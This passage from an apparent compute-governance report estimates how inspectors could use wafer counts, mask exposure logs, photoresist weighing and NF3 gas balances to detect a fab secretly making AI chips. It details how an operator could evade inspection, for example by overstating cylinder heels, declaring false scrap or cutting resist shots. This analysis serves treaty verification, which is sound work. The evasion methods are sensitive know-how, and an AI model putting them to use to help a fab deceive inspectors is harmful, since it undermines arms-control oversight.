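An operator could also understate how many times a wafer survives reclaim, which GINECHIP puts at three to five. A fab that needs 10,000 monitor wafers a month would have to buy 2,500 new ones if each survived three reclaims and so served four times, but only about 1,670 if each survived five and served six times. If the fab declared three and achieved five, it would have about 10,000 spare blanks a year. Inspectors would have trouble disproving the lower figure because reclaim losses vary. SEMI's *Silicon Reclaim Wafer Market Expected to Grow to $562 Million by 2019*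 (2018), from the industry's trade association, reports that suppliers struggled with yields from repeatedly reclaimed wafers.

The spare blanks would most likely be new, because a reclaimed wafer probably would not be good enough for an AI chip. SEMI's *Specification for Polished Reclaimed Silicon Wafers* covers wafers "intended for use in advanced device production", but the generations it names, 180 and 130 nanometres, are decades old.

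The research group's cost-saving advice would also close most of these gaps. It wanted each monitor wafer to be marked like a product wafer and to keep the same identity for life, with the reclaim firm rewriting the mark in the same place after polishing. The fab's software would record each wafer's thickness and how many times it had been reclaimed. Thickness gives inspectors a rough independent check, since every polish removes some silicon. Inspectors would also have to visit the reclaim firms, but SEMI's *Silicon Reclaim Wafer Market Forecast* counted only 20, down from 29 in 2008.

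Even if the blanks go unnoticed, hidden product wafers still add to the residuals, because they go through every step, while a monitor wafer typically goes through only a few.

### Scrapped wafers

Fabs keep their line yield, the share of wafers that survive production, private. Suppose a fab starts 600,000 wafers a year and scraps 2 percent of them, or 12,000. It could hide 3,600 finished wafers by declaring that it scrapped 2.6 percent. Inspectors couldn't call that figure implausible, because a single faulty machine can spoil hundreds of wafers before anyone notices.

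Inspectors would need to see the scrap. The fab could keep every scrapped wafer until an inspector had read its mark and watched a worker crush it. Broken wafers are harder to count, because the piece with the mark may be missing. A 300 mm wafer of standard thickness weighs about 128 grams, so inspectors could weigh the fragments to estimate how many wafers they came from. They could also look at a few fragments under a microscope to check that they came from product wafers and not from old monitor wafers.

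False scrap claims are harder to detect from material use when the wafer is declared scrapped at a late layer. If a fab declares that it scrapped a wafer at layer 5 but actually finishes it, the materials used for the remaining layers add to the residual. If it declares the wafer scrapped at the last layer, the declared materials match those used, and the false claim adds nothing to the residual. Inspectors who can't witness all the scrap should therefore start with wafers declared scrapped at late layers.

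### Good dies reported as bad

A fab can also divert chips without hiding any wafers. It can declare every wafer correctly and ship them all, but report some of the working dies as defective. No wafer count or material account can detect this, since bad dies use as much material as good ones.

An operator could divert chips undetected by slightly understating its yield. If 11 percent of the fab's wafers are for AI chips, it makes about 66,000 such wafers a year. Diverting 1.5 good dies from each would give about 100,000 H100s, and the operator would report an average of 44.5 usable dies per wafer instead of the true 46. Nobody outside would notice, because yields change from month to month and fabs keep them secret.

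This risk also exists outside treaties. In Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market*, Daniel DiMase, who runs Aerocyonics, mentions both overproduction and test rejects when discussing counterfeit parts.

Die-level records would let a fab count each die as an item. The testing machine already maps which dies on a wafer passed, and SEMI has a standard format for such maps. Huntley's *Traceability and Security across the Supply Chain* describes this format as a data model for any electronic assembly from a wafer upward. The fab can also give each die an identity. Semiconductor Engineering's *Untrusted Analog Components Add Risks For Critical Infrastructure* quotes DiMase on several ways to do this, including a number etched by laser or set in tiny fuses and tied to a certificate in the fab's database.

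Since that database belongs to the fab, inspectors would want someone else to hold a copy. Semiconductor Engineering's *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain* describes a scheme in which the fab issues certificates for each wafer under the chip designer's cryptographic keys, so that the chain of records begins with the designer. Inspectors could then compare the two companies' records, though this would not help if the fab and the designer were cheating together.

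Inspectors could also account for the rejected dies. A packaging plant picks the good dies off a sawn wafer and leaves the bad ones stuck to a film. If the plant kept these films, inspectors could check that every die marked bad on the map was still there. A missing die would need an explanation, and a substitute from another wafer would have the wrong identity. Inspectors could also retest some rejects before the wafers leave the fab. If the operator were underreporting good dies by 1.5 per wafer, about 8 percent of the declared rejects would work, and a random sample of 40 would almost certainly include one. A single working die wouldn't prove underreporting, because testers sometimes fail good dies by mistake. Some dies also count as good only if the designer is willing to sell them with faulty units switched off, so the inspectors and the fab would have to agree on what counts as a good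 die.

Following every die would be excessive for most products. Ilhan and colleagues suggest matching the level of assurance to how critical a chip is. This would suit the accounts well, with die records for AI chips and a wafer count for the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten want to track every AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation. They also think no other company currently matches TSMC in the scale or yield of advanced packaging, which stolen dies would still need.

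### Checking a sample

Inspectors can't stop a fab to examine every wafer. With 50,000 starts a month and three months in the fab, about 150,000 wafers are in process at once. Suppose the records for 300 of them are false, for example because the fab has declared AI wafers as phone chips. At 46 dies per wafer, these could make about 14,000 H100s. If the inspectors will accept a 5 percent chance of missing all 300, the IAEA's formula for sampling containers gives

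n ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/D)) = 150,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/300)) ≈ 1,490

At a 5 percent miss rate, the number of checks needed is close to three times the number of wafers divided by the number of false records. A larger diversion is easier to find, so if 900 records were false, about 500 checks would be enough.

The inspectors' chance of finding false wafers depends heavily on how they choose the 1,490. The 150,000 wafers fill about 6,000 boxes, and the 300 false ones might fill 12 of them. If the inspectors opened 60 boxes and checked all 1,500 wafers in them, they would have an 11 percent chance of opening one of the 12. If they took one wafer from each of 1,490 boxes, the chance would be about 97 percent. At two minutes a box, this would take about 50 hours. Fabs already have machines that sort wafers between boxes and read their marks, which would speed up the work, but the inspectors would want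 to read the marks with their own camera.

Inspectors also have to sample in two directions. If they pick wafers from the fab's list and go to find them, they can catch a declared wafer that is missing or doesn't match its record. They won't find undeclared wafers this way, because those aren't on the list. To find them, inspectors have to pick boxes from the floor and check the contents against the records.

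An operator could respond by marking an undeclared wafer with the same number as a declared one. This would be easy, because reclaim firms rewrite marks as a routine service. A sample of 1,490 would include both a given wafer and its copy only about once in 10,000 times. Inspectors would do much better by checking each sampled wafer's location against the log, which places each wafer in one box at any moment, while a copy would be in a different box. The fab would have to freeze its log at the start of the inspection so that nobody could change a recorded location before the inspectors got there.

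### What masks can show

The number of masks each process uses is fairly well known. TSMC published a graph of masks per process relative to its 16-nanometre generation. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm* estimates 87 masks for the 7-nanometre process and 81 for the 5-nanometre one, by measuring the graph's bars and assuming that the 16-nanometre process uses about 60. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, read the same graph as about 75 for 5 nanometres. Semiconductor Engineering's *Survey* reports an average of 76 for processes between 7 and 11 nanometres, from a poll of ten mask makers in 2016–17. The number fell at 5 nanometres because each EUV exposure replaced several older ones. That process uses more than ten EUV masks, and the first 3-nanometre process had about 25 EUV layers, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Fab Costs*.

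Most of the other masks at these generations are for older machines that use deep ultraviolet light, often with water between the lens and the wafer (immersion lithography). These masks last a long time. Glen Scheid of the memory maker Micron says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Luminary Panel Sees Progress In EUV Pellicle Adoption As Critical For EUV* that his company gets hundreds of thousands of wafers from one.

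EUV masks wear out sooner, mainly because of cleaning. A thin membrane called a pellicle normally keeps particles off a mask, but EUV pellicles block some of the light and break easily, so some fabs do without them. Particles then land on the mask, and each cleaning damages it slightly. In *Mask Contamination*, the independent analyst Chen assumes that a mask is cleaned every 20,000 wafers and lasts for ten cleanings, or 200,000 wafers. A fab that kept such a mask in constant use would replace it about twice a year.

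The wafers for 100,000 H100s would use up less than 2 percent of that life. The life is also uncertain. In a 2024 survey of experts by the industry's eBeam Initiative, 45 percent thought EUV masks without pellicles lasted less than 40 percent as long as immersion masks. The panel that discussed the result attributed the range of answers partly to differences in how far companies had progressed with EUV. The number of masks a fab buys therefore gives no useful estimate of the number of wafers it makes.

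Masks are more useful than wafers for identifying what a fab prints, because each mask is specific to one layer of one design. Scher and Thiergart list tracking raw materials as a way to monitor chip production but doubt that the materials are specific enough to AI. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests fab inspections to check that only authorized designs are in production, and a register of masks would be a direct way to do this. Inspectors could use die size to choose which masks to look at more closely, so they would not always need to see a design's secret details. An H100-sized die of 814 mm² nearly fills the 858 mm² that a machine can print at once, while a mask for phone chips has room for several dies. Size alone would not identify an AI chip, because some network and server chips are equally large and a designer could split an AI chip into smaller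 pieces.

### Counting exposures

A lithography machine has to identify the mask it loads and the wafer it is printing, so its log can show how many times it has used each mask. Dividing the number of exposures by the number needed to cover a wafer gives the number of wafer passes. With an H100-sized die, each exposure prints one die, so a wafer takes at least 63, plus any incomplete dies that the fab prints around the edge. The number of wafers is then

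wafers = (wafer passes − test wafers) / (1 + rework rate)

Rework adds to the count because a wafer with a badly printed layer passes under the mask twice. Suppose a fab declares 5,500 AI wafers a month, a rework rate of 2 percent and 55 test wafers on each mask. Each mask's log should then show 5,665 passes. If the fab also printed 300 undeclared wafers a month (3,600 a year), the log would show about 5,970. To explain the difference, the operator would have to claim a rework rate of about 7.6 percent for every mask in the set, because a hidden wafer needs all the layers.

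This signal is much easier to find than the one in the chemical accounts. The 3,600 hidden wafers are 0.6 percent of the fab's yearly starts, but they account for more than 5 percent of the passes under that one product's masks.

Real rework would differ from layer to layer, while hidden wafers would add the same number to every layer's count. If inspectors know the rework rate on each layer to within 1 percentage point, and the errors are independent, averaging over 81 masks reduces the error to about 0.11 points, or 6 wafers a month. If the errors all go in the same direction, averaging doesn't help, and the error stays at 1 point, or 55 wafers. By the 3.29 rule, the smallest detectable diversion is 20 wafers a month in the first case and about 180 in the second, both below 300. The rework rates are assumptions, since fabs don't publish them. Inspectors could measure rework from the log,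 where the same wafer's mark appears twice under the same mask. They should then check that the second pass wasn't an undeclared wafer with a copied mark, by looking for the extra solvent and the return trip through a stripping machine that real rework requires.

Test exposures are mainly a problem for EUV layers. A particle on the mask would print the same defect on every wafer, so a fab has to check regularly for repeating defects. A forum post, *Defect management for EUV without pellicles*, describes a procedure in which the fab prints specially prepared wafers with the production mask, inspects them, cleans the mask if it finds a repeating defect, and then prints and inspects again. Chen cites a figure of roughly one inspection every 100 wafers. If each inspection used a special wafer, tests would add about 1 percent to the count, and more whenever a mask needed several cleanings. An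 operator could declare extra tests to hide product wafers. Immersion masks need far fewer tests because a pellicle protects them, so the operator would have no good explanation for the same excess on those layers.

The log belongs to the operator, so inspectors would want their own count, perhaps from the kind of instrument Baker proposed for chip-making machines.

### Spare, worn-out and rejected masks

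Per-mask exposure counts cover only the masks that inspectors know about. An undeclared second set could print wafers without adding to any declared mask's count, although the machines' total exposures would still rise. The mask register therefore has to balance like the wafer account, with the masks made or received matching those destroyed or still on hand.

Fabs have ordinary reasons to own several copies of a mask. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change*, Ezequiel Russell of Micron explains that the company doesn't use EUV pellicles because they slow production too much. It has to clean its masks more often as a result, so it needs duplicates to keep the machines running during cleaning. Inspectors would have to add up the exposures from all the copies of a layer. In the same discussion, Harry Levinson, a lithography consultant, says that a fab printing an 800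 mm² GPU (the type of processor used for AI) would probably want a pellicle, because one particle could ruin every die. Spares may therefore be more common in memory plants.

Retired masks are also a risk. A fab might retire an EUV mask after ten cleanings because too many dies were failing, but someone who wanted only a few thousand wafers might accept the lower yield. Immersion masks usually have most of their life left when a product goes out of production. Unless inspectors watched the fab destroy a retired set, someone could keep using it to print wafers.

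Mask makers could report good masks as bad, just as a fab could with its dies. The average yield of EUV masks was 64.3 percent in the 2016–17 survey, so makers rejected about 55 masks for every 100 good ones. Yields have probably improved since, but inspectors would still need to see the rejects. The proposals that mention masks are anonymous or little known, but they cover this stage. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes tracking EUV masks, the blanks from which makers produce them, and pellicles, using barcodes or radio tags, with penalties for inventories that don't match. Counting blanks would give inspectors an upper limit on the number of masks, and each blank would have to end up as a declared mask or a destroyed reject.

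A mask register looks manageable if it covers only EUV masks. Semiconductor Engineering's *2019 eBeam Initiative Mask Makers Survey Results* counted 599,536 masks from 11 companies, of which 2,789 were for EUV. The EUV number must be much higher now. Every 5-nanometre wafer needs more than ten EUV masks, so an operator who couldn't hide those couldn't make use of undeclared masks for the other layers.

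## Photoresist: use per wafer and its variation

Every exposure needs a fresh coat of photoresist. A fab could leave masks out of the mask register, but it would still have to obtain resist to print wafers with them. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* says that a handful of Japanese companies make the vast majority of the world's resist, and that suppliers often tune the formula to one customer, process and type of feature.

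Switching to an untested product is also risky. In 2019 a problem with the resist at a TSMC plant, Fab 14B, cost the company $550 million, according to SemiAnalysis. Suppliers' records should therefore be a good check on how much resist a fab buys, but the amount each wafer needs is harder to estimate.

### From the bottle to the drain

The fullest public figures are in the OECD's *Emission Scenario Document on Photoresist Use in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2004) and its 2010 revision, which help regulators estimate how much resist factories release. Many of the figures date from 2003 or earlier, and the 2004 edition states that much of its data is anecdotal.

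Resist arrives in one-litre or one-gallon (3.8-litre) bottles, or in larger containers with a collapsible liner. Workers connect the container to the coating machine, known as a track, and a pump pushes the resist through a filter to a nozzle. The OECD assumes that up to 0.6 percent of the resist stays in a small bottle and that up to 1 percent of the rest ends up as residue in the equipment.

A new filter contains air, which could leave bubbles on the wafers, so the fab flushes the filter with resist before use. That resist doesn't coat any wafers. *Solvent pre-wetting as an effective start-up method for point-of-use* describes a test in which engineers wetted the filter with solvent first and then needed only enough resist to push the solvent out.

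The track often also wets the wafer with solvent to help the resist spread. The OECD estimates that 1 to 7 percent of the resist stays on the spinning wafer, and German industry put the figure at 4 percent. The rest collects in a surrounding bowl. Solvent may then remove the resist from the wafer's rim. After exposure, the developer dissolves about half of the remaining film, and the fab usually uses plasma to strip off the rest after etching.

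The Semiconductor PFAS Consortium's *PFAS Release Mapping from Semiconductor Manufacturing Photolithography Processes* (2023) describes the same path, except that two light-sensitive plastics, polyimide and polybenzoxazole, partly remain in the finished chip as a protective layer. Inspectors should account for these plastics separately and keep other spun-on liquids out of the resist account, such as the anti-reflective coatings that *Modeling PFAS in Semiconductor Manufacturing to Quantify Trade-offs* (2025) lists apart from resist.

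Waste would be a poor place to measure resist, because the spun-off resist goes into the same solvent waste as cleaning solvents and bottle residue. The industry still wants to know where the resist goes, because it contains PFAS, long-lasting fluorinated chemicals that regulators may restrict. *PFAS in semiconductor photolithography* (Dammel and Speed, 2024) presents a mass balance that divides these chemicals among the waste streams.

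The consortium plans a similar model and would survey fabs about how much photoresist goes into each stream. It defines each stream as a fraction of the total the fab uses, so the streams would add up to that total even if someone had stolen a bottle of resist.

### Litres per thousand wafers

One millilitre on each of a thousand wafers is a litre, so

litres per thousand wafers = coats per wafer × millilitres per coat

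The OECD gives a range of 0.5 to 5 millilitres of photoresist per coat. It uses 5 for small specialist plants, 3 for older large plants and 1.5 for newer large ones. These figures cover several wafer sizes and don't distinguish between resists made for different wavelengths of light, from the older i-line and KrF types to ArF and EUV. The calculations below assume 1.5 millilitres per coat for every type on a 300 mm wafer.

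The volume of photoresist used per wafer seems to depend more on the coating method than on wafer size. In slides for a US research centre on cleaner chipmaking, Peterson gives about 5 millilitres for a 200 mm wafer. The patent *Solvent prewet and method to dispense the solvent prewet* claims good films on wafers of the same size with only 0.5 millilitres, after wetting each wafer with 0.3 to 1 millilitre of solvent.

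Each wafer gets roughly one coat of photoresist per mask. The table uses the mask estimates given earlier and assumes 40 masks for a mature 28-nanometre process.

| Process | Coats per wafer | Litres per 1,000 wafers at 0.5 ml | At 1.5 ml | At 5 ml |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 40 | 20 | 60 | 200 |
| 16 nm | 60 | 30 | 90 | 300 |
| 7 nm | 87 | 44 | 131 | 435 |
| 5 nm | 81 | 41 | 122 | 405 |

At 122 litres per thousand wafers, a 5-nanometre fab starting 50,000 wafers a month would use about 6,100 litres of resist a month, or 73,000 litres (about 19,000 one-gallon bottles) a year. The OECD's largest model plant uses only about 13,000 kg a year because it applies 1,000 coats an hour, compared with about 5,600 for this fab. The 3,600 hidden wafers that might supply 100,000 H100s would need about 440 litres, or 115 bottles.

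Market data allow a rough check on how much EUV resist fabs use per coat. The research firm TECHCET estimated that the world would use 35,000 litres in 2021, up from 18,000 the year before, according to Semiconductor Digest. At 1.5 millilitres a coat, that would cover 23 million coats, or almost 2 million wafers with 12 EUV layers each. The world probably made fewer EUV wafers than that in 2021, since Epoch AI estimates that TSMC was making only about 2.3 million wafers a year across its whole 5-nanometre family in late 2025. Fabs therefore probably bought more than 1.5 millilitres per EUV coat, though some of that resist would have gone on flushing pipes and developing new processes.

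### What moves the ratio

The table lists several factors that change how much resist a fab uses per finished wafer. It gives the size of each effect as a share of the resist the 5-nanometre fab would otherwise use. The assumed figures are placeholders for what inspectors would find at a real plant.

| Cause | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Switching production from 5 nm to 7 nm | 7% more | Mask estimates |
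| One EUV exposure replacing three older ones | 2.5% less | Two fewer coats out of 81 |
| Rework | 2% more | Assumed |
| Bottle residue | Up to 0.6% | OECD |
| Residue in equipment | Up to 1% | OECD |
| Idle nozzles discarding stale resist | 0.9% | Assumes 200 nozzles, one shot every four hours |
| Expired stock | 1% | Assumed |
| Monitor wafers | 0.5–1.7% | Assumes two coats each, with 20–70 monitor wafers per 100 product wafers |
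| Cutting every coat from 1.5 to 1.0 ml | 33% less | Arithmetic |

The first two matter only if the fab declares resist per wafer instead of per coat. TechInsights' *Breaking Down the Environment 'Budgets' of Chipmaking* notes that EUV saves chemicals by removing patterning steps, and a count of coats would already reflect that saving. Inspectors would still need separate ratios for each resist and couldn't use a logic fab's figures for a memory plant. Semiconductor Digest attributed the growth in KrF resist in 2021 to three-dimensional flash memory.

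A reworked layer needs a second coat of photoresist. The OECD received no information on how many wafers fabs reprocess and assumed the number was negligible. That assumption is probably safe for estimating pollution, but not for an account meant to detect a difference of 0.6 percent. Inspectors would get a better count from the exposure logs.

Expired stock is easier for an operator to abuse. The operator could claim to have thrown away one percent of the fab's resist and use it instead. That would be 730 litres a year, enough for 6,000 wafers. Inspectors would want to weigh expired bottles and watch them leave for the incinerator.

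Resist use doesn't fall in proportion to film thickness, because so little of the resist stays on the wafer. A film one micrometre thick on a 300 mm wafer contains about 0.07 millilitres, or 5 percent of a 1.5-millilitre shot. A film a tenth as thick contains 0.5 percent, but the track still has to spread enough liquid to cover the wafer. Thin films tend to use less viscous resists, though, and in published tests those needed 0.4 to 0.5 millilitres a coat, against 0.9 to 1.0 for more viscous ones.

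### Steady scatter and sudden changes

Random variation between shots would hardly affect a fab's total photoresist use. If each shot varied by 2 percent, the error on the total over the 4 million coats in a month would be about 0.001 percent. Errors in setting the pumps matter more. If 200 pumps have independent errors of 1 percent each, the total is off by about 0.07 percent, but if engineers set them all against the same faulty standard, it is off by 1 percent.

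Changes to the recipe are a bigger problem. Fabs have good reason to use less resist per wafer, since it cost $0.40 to $1.25 a millilitre in the mid-2000s, by the OECD's figures. TECHCET's 2021 estimate of $51 million for 35,000 litres of EUV resist works out at about $1.46 a millilitre. Cutting too much risks bare patches and more rework, so fabs would probably cut in small steps, a few layers at a time.

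If the 5-nanometre fab cut the shot from 1.5 to 1.4 millilitres on 10 of its 81 layers without telling the inspectors, it would save 1 millilitre per wafer, or 600 litres a year. That is only 0.8 percent of its resist, but it is enough for about 5,000 hidden wafers, and the total would still balance.

Separate accounts for each resist would expose this trick if no other layers used the same resist as those ten. The hidden wafers would need about 70 litres of that resist, so its total use would be about 530 litres below the expected amount. The hidden wafers' other 71 layers would use about 530 litres more of the other resists than the declared wafers required. An operator could avoid the mismatch only by cutting the volume of nearly every resist used per wafer by about the same percentage.

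Changing a resist's formula can also change the volume needed per wafer. Kuo (2013), in *The correlation between ArF resist dispense volume and surface tension*, tested different ArF resists with two pre-wet systems to see how the resists' physical properties affect the volume needed. Pressure to remove PFAS will probably lead to more formula changes. TechInsights' *Beyond the Resist* reports that Fujifilm has announced customer samples of a fluorine-free ArF resist.

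Inspectors should plot the volume per coat for each resist every week, and measure it again whenever the fab changes a recipe. A change caused by a new recipe would start on the date the recipe took effect and affect only the layers it covers. Hidden wafers would raise the apparent volume per coat on every layer they pass through.

### Checking a declared ratio

Inspectors could weigh bottles before and after use. A full one-gallon bottle holds 3.8 litres, and with 0.6 percent left behind it should coat about 2,518 wafers at 1.5 millilitres each. A scale accurate to one gram would measure the contents to about 0.03 percent. They could then divide the resist used by the number of coats in the track's log. Weighing the used bottles would also catch an operator who set aside half-full ones as empty.

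Hidden wafers are hard to detect this way because they change the result very little. If they add 0.6 percent to the fab's output, each bottle runs out about 15 coats early, and an extra flush of the nozzle could use as much resist. The operator also keeps the log and could declare a larger shot to explain a bottle that ran out early.

Pump counters would help separate flushes from coats if they recorded where each shot went. Some suppliers build flow measurement into the pump. Shiraishi's *Novel Bubble Sensing Systems for Advanced Lithography* describes an Entegris system that combines a flowmeter with software that detects air. Inspectors could test the counter by dispensing shots into a cup on a balance. With the 2 percent scatter assumed above, the average of 100 shots would be accurate to 0.2 percent.

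Inspectors would also want to watch ordinary production. A batch of 25 wafers takes about 37.5 millilitres of resist, and a scale under the bottle that reads to 0.1 gram would measure this to about 0.3 percent. Variation in the pump's output adds 0.4 percent, so one batch gives the ratio to about 0.5 percent and ten batches to about 0.15 percent, provided the scale has no constant error.

A fab could still cheat by dispensing more resist than usual during an inspected run. The extra resist spins off the edge of the wafer and barely changes the film's thickness, so inspectors couldn't detect the cheating by measuring the film afterwards. If the fab dispensed 1.6 millilitres per coat during the inspection and 1.5 after the inspectors left, it would gain enough unaccounted resist for 40,000 wafers a year.

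Inspectors could make this harder by arriving unannounced and weighing shots before anyone can change the settings. They could also take a digital fingerprint of the recipe file and fit their own sealed meter to a sample of nozzles.

Commercial data would reveal only large exaggerations. SEMI and Linx Consulting sell a quarterly report that includes material costs per wafer by process generation, according to I-Connect007's *SEMI, Linx Consulting Unveil Wafer Fab Materials Quarterly Report*. A fab that claimed to use twice as much resist as its competitors would stand out, but one that claimed 3 percent more wouldn't.

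### Dry resist

Some EUV layers no longer need liquid resist. In a dry process, such as the one Lam Research sells, gases react on the wafer and leave a thin light-sensitive film, usually containing tin. This avoids spin-coating waste, but some of the gas passes through unused, and some coats the chamber walls, so the fab has to clean and recondition the chamber.

For these layers, the fab would have to declare grams of the tin compound per coat, because a ratio in litres per thousand wafers doesn't apply. Inspectors would weigh the containers the compound comes in. A film 30 nanometres thick on a 300 mm wafer has a volume of about 0.002 cubic centimetres and weighs about 4 milligrams, assuming a density of 2 grams per cubic centimetre. If a tenth of the compound ends up in the film, which is also an assumption, each coat uses about 40 milligrams.

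With 12 dry layers per wafer, the 5-nanometre fab would then use about 25 kg a month. The 3,600 hidden wafers would take less than 2 kg, which would be much easier to smuggle in than the 65 litres of liquid resist needed for the same layers. But film thickness is better evidence of consumption for dry resist than for liquid resist, because a thicker dry film generally takes more of the compound.

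The fab could also hide wafers by misreporting a switch from liquid to dry resist. If it moved 5 of its 12 EUV layers to dry resist but still declared them as liquid, it would overstate its need for liquid EUV resist by 375 litres a month. It could coat hidden wafers with this surplus and keep the EUV account balanced, although those wafers would still need KrF and ArF resist for their other layers. Inspectors could count the wafers entering each dry-resist machine and deduct those coats from the liquid account.

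### How uncertain a resist balance would be

The table gives estimated errors, each as one standard deviation, in an annual account of liquid resist for the 5-nanometre fab. All the figures are assumptions guided by the sizes above. The first column is for inspectors who mostly accept the operator's figures for losses and volume per coat. The second is for inspectors who weigh shots and empty bottles, read the exposure logs, meter a sample of flushes and watch the fab dispose of expired stock.

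| Source of error | Operator's figures | Inspectors' measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Volume per coat | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Rework | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Flushes, filters and cleaning | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Expired stock | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Monitor wafers | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Bottle residue and weighing | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| Combined, if the errors are independent | 1.7% | 0.4% |

The stock on hand adds little error, because inspectors can count sealed bottles. If 200 part-used bottles are each uncertain by 0.4 litres, the opening and closing counts together add an error of about 8 litres, which is 0.13 percent of a month's use and 0.01 percent of a year's.

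Adding up more months wouldn't reduce the other errors much, since a mistaken rework rate or a wrongly set pump is likely to stay wrong. Unreported recipe changes could also make the account much less accurate. Four cuts like the one on ten layers would shift the account by more than 3 percent, which is much larger than the other errors in the table.

A reasonable range for sigma is therefore 0.4 to 1.7 percent of annual consumption, if the fab reports its recipe changes. Even 0.4 percent is two to five times too large to detect the wafers for 100,000 H100s from resist alone.

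## Gases and wet chemicals: the accounting fabs already do

Inspectors would have to build their accounts for resist from scratch, but for many gases they could start from records that fabs in the United States already keep for climate reporting. Fabs etch wafers and clean machines with gases that contain fluorine, and most of these gases warm the atmosphere far more per kilogram than carbon dioxide does. The US rule, in eCFR's *Electronics Manufacturing* (2010), therefore requires plants to report how much of each gas they used and how much escaped if their estimated emissions exceed the equivalent of 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The rule was still in the federal code in July 2026.

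The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, publishes similar methods for countries that compile national inventories. The current version, *Electronics Industry Emissions* (Beu, Raoux and colleagues, 2019), is part of a refinement of the panel's 2006 guidelines and uses much the same gas balance as the US rule.

### From cylinder to consumption

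Both methods calculate a plant's yearly use of a gas as

C = IB − IE + A − T

where

- C is the amount consumed,
- IB is the amount in containers at the beginning of the year,
- IE is the amount in containers at the end,
- A is the amount bought or otherwise received,
- T is the amount that left the plant unused.

T is mostly gas that goes back to the supplier inside used containers. Fabs replace a container before it is quite empty, and the trade calls the remainder the heel. It comes to

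T = Σ (h × N × F)

where h is the heel as a fraction of a full container, N is the number of containers returned, F is the full capacity, and Σ adds the results for all container sizes. Beu and colleagues allow a default heel of 10 percent. A fab can also work out its own from the weight or pressure at which it changes containers, and the US rule requires this.

The examples below use nitrogen trifluoride (NF₃), the main gas for cleaning machines in fabs. Few public figures exist for its use per wafer, but two numbers from Beu and colleagues give a rough range. The industry emits an average of 0.15 kg of NF₃ per square metre of silicon before exhaust treatment, and 2 to 18 percent of the gas passes through a machine unreacted. This implies that fabs use 60 to 530 grams per 300 mm wafer. The calculations here assume 180 grams, so a fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month would use 108 tonnes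 a year. The 3,600 hidden wafers that might supply 100,000 H100s would need 648 kg.

Suppose this fab buys NF₃ in 500 kg containers. It begins the year with 30 full containers, buys 250, ends with 40 and returns 240 that each still hold 10 percent of their gas. C is then 15,000 − 20,000 + 125,000 − 12,000 = 108,000 kg.

A fab could easily hide gas by overstating the heel, the gas left in a returned container. Under the US rule, it must weigh the container or measure its pressure only if the remaining gas differs from the usual amount by more than 20 percent. If the usual heel is 10 percent, a container returned with 8 percent is exactly 20 percent below it and needn't be measured. A 500 kg container would then supply 460 kg while the account showed 450 kg. Over 240 containers, the difference would be 2,400 kg, enough for about 13,300 wafers. The rule does require a new heel factor when a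 fab moves its change-out point by more than 5 percent, but only the fab would know about the change. Inspectors would need to weigh every container that leaves or get the weights from the supplier.

Containers connected to the pipes also cause error, because both methods count them as full. Suppose ten are in service at any time, each equally likely to be at any level between full and the heel. The two counts together then add an error of about 580 kg, which is 0.5 percent of a year's use but 6.5 percent of a month's. A monthly account would therefore have to put the connected containers on scales.

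### From consumption to emissions

A climate regulator wants to know what goes up the chimney, so the calculation continues. The fab first divides each gas among types of process, such as etching or chamber cleaning, because the share that reacts differs so much between them. Then, for each type,

emissions = Cₚ × (1 − U) × (1 − a × d × t)

where

- Cₚ is the amount of gas that the process type used,
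- U is the share that reacts in the machine,
- a is the share of the gas used in machines with exhaust treatment (abatement),
- d is the share of the gas that the treatment destroys,
- t is the share of the time that the treatment is working.

The gas can also turn into other greenhouse gases inside the machine. To count these by-products, the fab replaces (1 − U) with the kilograms of by-product formed per kilogram of gas used.

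When a 300 mm fab cleans chambers with an NF₃ remote plasma, which breaks up the gas before it enters the chamber, 1.8 percent of the NF₃ comes out unreacted, compared with 16 percent in etching. If the example fab uses 90 percent of its NF₃ for remote cleaning and the rest for etching, each use releases about 1.7 tonnes before abatement. An emissions account therefore has to record how much gas each process uses, whereas a wafer account can work with the total.

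Abatement then removes most of what is left. Assuming every machine has an abatement system that destroys 95 percent of the gas and works 98 percent of the time, about 240 kg of the original 108 tonnes escapes. The 3,600 hidden wafers would add less than 1.5 kg, while a one-percentage-point drop in the abatement system's uptime would add 33 kg.

The published uncertainties also make exhaust a poor guide to consumption. Beu and colleagues give them as 95 percent ranges around the default factors, calculated by doubling the relative standard deviation of the measurements behind each factor. For 300 mm plants, the uncertainty in the unreacted share is 60 percent for carbon tetrafluoride (CF₄) in etching, 200 percent for hexafluorobutadiene (C₄F₆), and 400 percent for NF₃ in remote cleaning. Uncertainties above 100 percent make little literal sense because the share can't fall below zero, and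 they probably reflect a few machines that perform much worse than the rest.

These ranges are for individual processes, and some of the differences will average out in a fab that runs hundreds of recipes. Within a single recipe, the emission factor typically varies by less than 5 percent from wafer to wafer. A fab can also measure its own factors by testing the exhaust stacks while it records the gas going into the connected machines. Inspectors could repeat this test to check whether the declared machines were using the gas, but measuring the incoming gas would be a better way to estimate how many wafers the fab made in a year.

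### The 20 percent tolerance

A fab that can't meter each process may use an engineering model to divide its gas consumption among processes. The model must be based on something countable, such as wafer starts or the number of times wafers pass through a machine. The US rule requires the fab to check the model by comparing modelled and actual consumption of the fluorinated gas it uses most by weight, over at least 30 days of representative production. The difference may not exceed 20 percent of actual consumption.

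This is nearly the residual described earlier, and it is the best public evidence that fabs can calculate one, but the tolerance is far too wide for safeguards. If the model were otherwise perfect, a fab could make 25 percent more wafers than it entered in the model and still pass, because a fifth of its consumption could go undeclared, which equals a quarter of the declared amount. For the example fab, that is 150,000 extra wafers a year. The rule also requires the fab to round the difference to two significant figures, so 20.4 percent would pass.

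Most fabs' models are presumably better than the rule requires. If we assume that modelled consumption stays within the 20 percent limit 95 percent of the time, the standard deviation is about 10 percent, and by the 3.29 rule the smallest detectable excess would be about a third of production.

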